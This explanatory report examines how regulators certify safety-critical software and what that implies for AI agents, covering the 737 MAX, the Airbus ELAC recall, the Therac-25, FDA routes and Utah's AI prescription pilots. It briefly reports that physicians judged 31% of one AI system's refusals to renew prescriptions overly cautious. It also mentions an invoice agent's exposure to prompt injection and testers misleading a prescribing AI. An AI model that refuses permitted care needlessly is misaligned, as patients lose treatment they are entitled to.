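Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the MAX. The FAA has never had enough staff to examine every part of every design, so it has long authorised private individuals to make approval findings for it. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a scheme it created in 2005, it can authorise a company to run a unit of such people, who are paid by the company. By contrast, the outside evaluators whom some AI developers now host do not work for the developer. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had a little over 40.

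The FAA's software circular also allows the agency to stay out of the liaison work on a piece of software, in which case the applicant may treat the liaison objectives as satisfied once it has produced the listed documents. In a 2020 timeline of the MAX's certification, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

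A good argument for delegation is that the maker's engineers know the design better than any outsider, and that it lets a regulator with limited staff concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous. But the regulator relies mostly on the maker to learn which parts those are. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

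The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a more serious omission in its 2020 report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. This contradicted the assumption on which Boeing's safety assessment rested. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result, but none reported it to the agency.

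Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a small change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about how MCAS worked. The group, which set training requirements, then left MCAS out of its report, and the function did not appear in airline manuals or training. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines.

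In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, cited by the House committee, 39% of those who responded said they perceived undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

The FAA was also slow to withdraw approval. After the first crash, it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days after China, when most other large regulators had already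 acted.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. Congress meanwhile changed the delegation system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020:

- Makers must tell the FAA about any system that can manoeuvre the aircraft without a pilot's command.
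- The FAA must approve each new member of a company's delegated unit, and can fine supervisors who interfere with their work.
- It may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

The last of these addresses the MCAS failure most directly. But the law left the basic arrangement in place, and the company still pays the people who make the findings. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect salaries and the order of layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA gave Boeing back a limited power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA inspectors and Boeing staff issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

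### The Airbus recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, states that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes US investigation records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

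Airbus traced the problem to the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps to move the aircraft's control surfaces. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines dated 28 November, attributes the vulnerability to the ELAC B hardware running software version L104 when exposed to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the airframe. Earlier software on the same hardware and another model of the computer were unaffected. EASA also says that a software update introduced the susceptibility.

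Aircraft designers have long known that a high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual protections. Several channels make the same calculation and outvote the one that was hit, and software can keep spare copies of important values. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection in software. He calls this a guess, and the official investigation was still open when he wrote. If he is right, the cause was again a gap in the requirements or design that testing against those requirements would not reveal.

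The response was much faster than for the MAX. Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the incident. The company approved the technical content itself under its design approval from EASA, a European form of delegation. EASA and the FAA both made the work compulsory the same day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced the emergency order, retains the order's main rule that airlines had to replace or modify the computers before the next flight, except for a short flight without passengers to a place where mechanics could do the work.

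This was possible because each airline knew which software each aircraft carried. Airlines needed more than a list of version numbers, because Airbus's alert covered all the newer A320neo-family aircraft with L104, but older ones only if they had a certain type of wingtip or a particular setting for relieving loads on the wing. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the order applied to 2,007 US aircraft and that about 550 of them needed the change. For the invoice agent, the equivalent record would list each customer's model version, instructions, tools and permissions.

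The fix was to reinstall the previous software version, L103+. A mechanic checked the part number, loaded the old software into the first of the two computers, confirmed the new number, then repeated this on the second. Mechanics had to remove any computer that could not be reloaded in place. Airlines had to report to Airbus within a week of finishing. Airbus expected the job to take three hours of labour, which the FAA priced at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for the US fleet, excluding parts. Cancelled flights would have cost far more. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that the older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed modification (Airbus, 2025).

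A rollback needs an earlier version that is still approved, available and compatible with the systems around it. Airlines own their copies of the software, but a vendor that rents a model can go back only if the AI developer still offers the old version. Even in aviation, the paperwork took longer than the repair. EASA issued its replacement order in July 2026, after a public consultation. The order clarified which computers were affected, allowed newer ones as substitutes, and gave airlines seven days to amend their flight manuals.

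The 29 days before the alert would also be expensive for a busier system. The invoice agent makes nearly a million payments in that time, so its vendor would need a way to limit losses before anyone found the cause.

Airlines can also decline an approved update, which customers of a hosted model often cannot do. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that US airlines have for years avoided the newest flight-management software for the 737 MAX because of its faults, and have kept a version almost a decade old. One fault, which WestJet first encountered in November 2024, can occur during aborted landings and, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, can disengage the automated flight guidance. In October 2026 the FAA decided it was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full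 control and the cockpit indications are clear. That may well be correct, but the airlines' caution suggests that approval alone did not persuade them the software was ready for use.

### Why requirements-based tracing fails for learned software

DO-178C assumes that people write the requirements, turn them into a design, and turn the design into code that another person can read. A neural network has requirements too, but its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training process sets from data, and no engineer can point to the number that implements a given requirement. For this reason, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a new standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324*. According to the committee's presentation of the draft (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), people cannot directly understand the design of a learned model, and they cannot trace the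 low-level design that the machine produces back to what the function needs.

The coverage rule also loses most of its value, because the program that runs a neural network mainly multiplies and adds, with few decisions of the *A and (B or C)* kind. A handful of inputs can exercise nearly all of the program's lines yet reveal very little about what the network will do with the next input. Zietsman adds that language models often choose their output partly at random, so repeating a test may not give the same result.

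Levy and Perl cite work that used mathematical proof to verify exact safety properties of a collision-avoidance system's neural networks, which had about 300 neurons each. They put the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than the models inside agents have.

### What Europe proposes in its place

EASA instead asks for evidence about data, training and performance within a stated operating domain, which corresponds to an agent's operating scope. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists what an applicant should show: that its data are representative and correctly labelled, that the model performs well on cases outside the training data, and that it remains stable under small disturbances. The maker must also control changes and monitor performance in service. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical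 ways of producing such evidence.

EASA grades AI by its relationship to the human user. Level 0 systems automate information without any link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The invoice agent would be roughly Level 3 for payments below $10,000. EASA cautions that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the role expected of that person is realistic in abnormal conditions, a question that also applies to Boeing's assumption about pilots.

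None of this is a binding technical requirement yet. EASA's 2024 concept paper gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), and took comments until 12 August. Formal rulemaking began in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which EASA wrote partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* describes the proposal as the first of two stages. Pilots have pressed for stricter limits. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision.

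ARP6983/ED-324 is meant to do for learned software what DO-178C does for conventional code. Its first edition covers only models that are trained on labelled examples before installation and do not learn afterwards, and it cannot be used where Level A or B assurance is required. The draft treats the model and the software that prepares its data as one unit, sets requirements for that unit at system level, and scales the objectives to the harm a failure could cause. Cybersecurity and human factors are outside its scope, though the committee has begun separate work on both.

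The committee started in 2019. A first ballot on the draft standard closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

An AI system that writes aircraft software may be easier to approve than one that flies the aircraft, because the code it produces can be ordinary code that people can trace and test under DO-178C. EASA's September paper suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

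Zietsman summarises the rules for changes in DO-330, the companion standard for tools. A qualified tool needs no new assessment if neither it nor its environment changes. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, an impact analysis determines how much of the qualification the applicant must repeat. A company using a hosted model could not rely even on the first rule, because the model can change without notice.

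The invoice agent would fall outside the first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 for several reasons. Developers usually train the language models inside agents partly by reinforcement learning, which the draft leaves for a later edition. The agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, and the draft does not yet cover security.

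## Medical software: approving the product, the maker or the changes, from 1985

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), belonged to the Canadian government and had installed 11 of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

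The FDA has used or tested three ways of approving medical software: comparing a product with an earlier one, vetting its maker, and agreeing in advance which changes the maker may make. The Therac-25 is a useful test of all three because it combined reused software, a trusted maker and a change that removed protection.

### The Therac-25

The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, using about 100 times the current of an electron treatment. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a patient could receive a beam with nothing to spread or weaken it.

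AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection, and reused some of that software from the older machines. The Therac-20's software later turned out to have related faults, but they had injured nobody because the hardware interlocks were still there. The invoice agent's $10,000 limit is a similar interlock if the bank link enforces it, but not if it is only an instruction to the model.

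One programmer wrote the software over several years and left little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that it had been tested for 2,700 hours but, when questioned, said he meant 2,700 hours of use. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification.

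The program ran several tasks at once, and these read and changed the same stored values without proper coordination. In Tyler, Texas, an operator who entered X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds could leave the machine set partly for each mode. The fault became more likely as operators got faster with practice. A different fault caused the 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington. A counter rose by one on each pass through a set-up routine but could hold only 256 values, so every 256th pass returned it to zero, and at zero the software skipped its check of the turntable.

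These were coding errors, which Leveson and Turner consider unusual. Most computer-related accidents come from faulty or incomplete requirements, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

AECL dismissed the early warnings. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers said it could not. The physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

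Seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose". The operator kept pressing the key to proceed until the machine shut down. Operators usually did this because the machines often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose warnings on some days. If most alerts on the invoice agent's approval screen are false alarms, its users may also routinely proceed past them.

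AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault but suspected a switch. It changed the switch mechanism and claimed that this cut the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. Its letter to American users did not mention that a patient had been hurt. In February 1986, AECL told the hospital in Yakima that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it already knew of the Hamilton injury and faced a lawsuit over the Georgia one.

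Regulators had too little information and acted slowly on what they had. American rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA apparently learned of the Georgia overdose only after two more in Tyler in March and April 1986. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate fault and to add an independent check on the turntable, but AECL only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

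The FDA declared the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, defective in May 1986, 11 months after the first overdose. Clinics could still use it while AECL and the agency exchanged drafts of a repair plan. After the sixth overdose, in January 1987, the American and Canadian regulators told AECL to warn customers against using it for routine treatment. AECL submitted the final plan that July, after five earlier versions, and it included hardware safeguards against software errors. In 1990 Congress required hospitals, as well as manufacturers, to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. Federal auditors had estimated that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in hospitals.

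### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), after a section of federal law. The maker chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and must show that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question or make the new device less safe or effective. The evidence is often laboratory testing. According to Healthcare Brew (2025), the FDA does not normally require clinical data for this route.

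The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Approval by comparison saves makers from repeating work on familiar products, but small differences can add up to a large one over a chain of comparisons. Comparison is also risky where safety depends on what surrounds the software. The Therac-20's record provided little evidence of how the same routines would behave without its interlocks.

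The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, TechTarget reports. The main study of their recalls, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) by Lee, Kramer, Sandri and colleagues, covered 950 devices authorised through November 2024. Sixty of those devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function, according to MedTech Dive. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

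The recalled products mostly lacked clinical validation, and the researchers suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. This is plausible, but the study cannot establish the cause. The recalled products also came mostly from publicly traded companies, which may sell more units and have more users to notice faults. The 6.3% figure probably understates the lifetime rate, since some devices had been on sale for only a few months when the count ended. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. However, a recall can be a minor correction and does not imply that anyone was hurt.

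Tinglong Dai, the study's lead author, proposed that the FDA either require human studies before clearance or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (quoted in Optometry Times, 2025). The second option may suit agents better. A 2025 review cited by Healthcare Brew found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before sale often perform worse in varied real-world settings, so an early trial would not remove the need for later evidence.

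### Approving the maker

In 2017 the FDA began testing an alternative, the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. The agency would certify a company's internal processes and then review its individual products more lightly. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances*.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the steps in the Pre-Cert model. The FDA would first appraise the company's "organizational excellence". It would then decide whether a given product needed review before sale, carry out a shortened review if so, and monitor the product's performance in use. To test the model, the agency planned to apply it both to new products and to ones it had already reviewed in the ordinary way. It wanted to find out whether the appraisal and the shortened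 review together gave as good a basis for a decision as a conventional application.

Most of the measurements were of the company, covering how it developed software, managed risk, handled complaints and tracked its products. FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), identified 250 performance indicators and metrics. Jones (2022) complained in a mailing-list post, *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program* ("FAA" should be "FDA"), that the report contained no key findings. The complaint is partly justified, because a list of 250 possible measures does not show which of them predict a safe product.

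The FDA also concluded that it lacked the legal power to run the programme. Medical device law directs the agency to judge the device by its risk class and evidence, and no provision let it accept a maker's good record in place of part of that evidence. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* notes that at least one expert had warned of the problem early on. Three senators had questioned the legal basis in 2018, according to Enzyme's *FDA Pilot SaMD Precertification Program Offers Few Insights* (2022). The FDA said that any new powers should add to the existing routes without replacing them, but Congress has not created such a certificate for makers.

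The pilot could not show whether products from certified makers would harm fewer patients. Its nine companies were volunteers, and their products still needed ordinary authorisation, so the FDA had no group of products sold because of the maker's certificate to compare with conventionally cleared ones. To detect a fall in the recall rate from, say, 6% to 3%, it would have needed roughly 750 products in each group.

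Boeing illustrates the risk of relying on a maker's certificate. It would probably have scored well on an appraisal of its engineering processes in 2016, when its employees were withholding what they knew about MCAS. A certificate might still help a regulator decide how closely to inspect each product, provided that the regulator can withdraw the certificate quickly.

### Approving the changes in advance

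Under the ordinary rules, a maker needs new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The maker first decides whether a change meets that threshold. This arrangement suits machine-learning software poorly, because retraining on new data may improve it several times a year. But there is good reason to review such changes, since changes made after release caused most of the software recalls that the FDA counted in the 1990s.

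The FDA proposed a compromise for AI devices in 2019, the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, three months after the Pre-Cert report, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The maker submits the plan with its application, and the agency reviews the two together. A plan has three parts:

- *The description of modifications* lists the particular changes the maker expects to make, such as retraining a scan reader to work with another brand of scanner.
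- *The modification protocol* sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users.
- *The impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change that falls within it and passes the tests, without a new application. A change that fails the tests cannot be released under the plan. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, and a new intended use would in most cases need a fresh submission.

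For the invoice agent, a plan might allow the vendor to adopt a new version of the same model after testing it on 10,000 stored invoices. The plan could require that the new version make no payments to a wrong account and produce no more mismatches than the old one. The vendor could follow a shorter protocol for rewording an instruction. The plan would not cover adding a tool that edits suppliers' bank details.

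Approving a plan for changes handles frequent updates better than product clearance or maker certification, because one assessment of the plan covers many releases. Its two weaknesses are that the maker runs the tests itself and may keep trying until a version passes. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An assessor could reduce the problem by holding back some test cases and requiring the maker to log every attempt.

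The plans' other weakness is that the maker has to control when the change happens, and a vendor renting a hosted model often cannot. Lee and colleagues' recall data are of little use for judging how well the plans work, because the sample ends just before the FDA's final guidance.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

The US state of Utah has gone further in letting software act alone. It can set aside particular state rules for one named product, for up to a year at a time, while officials gather evidence about it. On 5 October 2026 it began such a pilot with Nolla Health, whose app diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made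 until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

Other accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the second stage has its own 500 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter terms. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a patient or refers them to a person. Later audits are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions.

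The app chooses only among pre-approved skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, using facial images and structured clinical data. Fixed rules exclude minors, pregnant patients and severe cases, and the app may not order oral drugs. If a severe adverse event occurs, Nolla must report it to the state within 24 hours, and physicians must resume reviewing every prescription. By contrast, clinics kept using the Therac-25 for 20 months after its first overdose.

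The pilot is legally a temporary waiver, not a certificate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from advertising a state endorsement or using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA has authorised it.

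The physician reviews can rule out only fairly high error rates. After *n* cases without an error, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At that rate, *n* cases in a row would be error-free only one time in 20. The table also gives the chance that a system with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would make no errors in the reviewed cases.

| Cases with no error | Highest error rate not excluded | Chance of a clean run at one error in 1,000 |
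|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |

So even if physicians find no errors in 500 cases, the software could still write one wrong prescription for every 167 patients. The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error, that later patients resemble the first 500, and that the software stays the same. The state's 95% agreement rule is looser still, because a true disagreement rate of about 10% could produce only five disagreements in 100 cases. In the last stage, an error that affects one prescription in 1,000 would appear in a 10% sample about once in every 10,000 prescriptions.

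These limits may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and reversible. They would be too weak for a heart drug or for the invoice agent, which could make 6,000 wrong payments a month at an error rate of 0.6%.

Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published results from the pilot. Nolla says that before the launch, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the physician team that oversees the pilot, an arrangement similar to the FAA's delegation to Boeing's staff. However, Utah uses outside auditors to examine anonymised decision logs.

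The closest results come from Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months, when physicians still checked every case. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician then reviewed the cases the first had questioned, which raised the agreement to 97%. This second review could only raise the figure, because it left out the cases where the first physician had agreed with the system. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. When the system declined to renew, physicians called 31% of its referrals overly cautious.

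After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that outside testers found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after it was running. Officials kept the pilot going, set up a joint working group with the board, and later removed two drugs from the list.

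They also tightened the requirement for moving to lighter review. Originally, Doctronic needed only 250 renewals across all the drugs, an average of little more than one per drug. It now needs 250 within each group of medications before that group can move to lighter review. This makes it harder to overlook errors on rarer drugs because of a good record on common, easy ones. Certifiers of agents could similarly set a separate threshold for each kind of task.

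In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials asked for help with about 40 new proposals. One long-term option in the slides resembles a doctor's career, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" under state supervision, and then continuing enforcement. If each of the 40 pilots started with two physicians each checking the same 100 patients, the first stage would require 8,000 reviews, which is manageable. Expert vetting is probably the tighter limit, since most applicants go through several rounds of revision before a pilot begins.

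## What testing can prove about rare failures, from 1986

If physicians find no error in 500 of Nolla's acne prescriptions, they cannot rule out an error rate of one in 167. The same limit applies to any certificate based on counting failures. Researchers in aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars worked out the consequences long before anyone proposed certifying AI agents.

### The limit from a clean record

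If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

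To exclude more than one wrong payment in 100,000, the invoice agent's vendor needs about 300,000 payments in a row without an error. Live use generates that many in nine days. Each error found raises the number:

| Wrong payments found | Payments needed to exclude a rate above 1 in 100,000 | Days of live use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 9 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 14 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 19 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 23 |

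A good agent can easily fail the strictest version of this test. If its true error rate is one in a million, it has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300,000 payments.

The nine days cover only making the payments. Someone must still check whether each one was right, and a supplier may not complain about a missing payment for weeks. If the true error rate is one in 10,000, about 30 payments will have gone wrong during the test.

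The payments also aren't fully independent, because invoices from one supplier look alike. In the extreme case, 300,000 payments might come from 1,000 invoice templates, and the agent might treat every invoice on a template the same way. The record would then amount to about 1,000 trials, and the limit would be 0.3%.

A material update to the model weakens or voids this evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that a bad repair to a fault can make a program worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. If the invoice agent's model changed every week, each version would make about 233,000 payments, so none would reach 300,000.

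### Why a billion hours is out of reach

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is no more than one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing by testing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

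Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, looked for ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

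They then tried reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar pattern in a real command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs improve reliability less.

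Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for software that receives few inputs in service but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could reach their target. Ashmore (2014) also argues, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

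The invoice agent is closer to this exception than a flight control system is. Each firm gives it about 500 payments a month, and the vendor can replay stored invoices on many machines at once. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, that when tests are easy to simulate, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides that an answer is right. An answer key with one mistake in every 10,000 entries cannot support a claim of one error in 100,000.

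According to their 1993 paper, someone who knows only that a system has run for a time *t* without failing should believe it has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of running for a further time *s* without failing. The chance is 50% when the two periods are equal. After nine days without a wrong payment, the invoice agent would have only a 2.4% chance of going a further year without one.

They applied similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has succeeded on all *n* earlier products, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. That is well below what a critical system needs, which is a good reason to be cautious about certifying makers instead of products.

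### The RAND estimate for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied these methods to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

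Showing an improvement takes much longer. If the cars were 20% safer, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Ordinary crashes are more common, so the equivalent test for them would need 65 million miles, or three years of driving.

How many years the testing takes depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Derek Jones, a critic of the RAND report, called one of its estimates "just silly" for assuming only 100 cars. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked what evidence could justify allowing mass use in the first place, whereas a large fleet builds its record after mass use is allowed. Waymo has since built such a record, but it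 did so in public service.

The same objection applies to the invoice agent's nine days, because the agent is paying real bills during them. A certifier that wants this evidence has to allow some use before it decides. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as evidence arrives. Utah's staged pilots work roughly this way.

### Programs that fail together

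Engineers protect against hardware faults by running several components and taking a majority vote. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed doing the same with software, using versions written by separate teams. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each worked from the same specification to write a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested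 reference program.

Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases.

Most of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults the researchers had analysed affected programs from both universities.

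The experiment covered one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers. Supporters of voting criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the main result. Littlewood and Strigini report that several versions used together fail less often than one, but that the gain is much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently.

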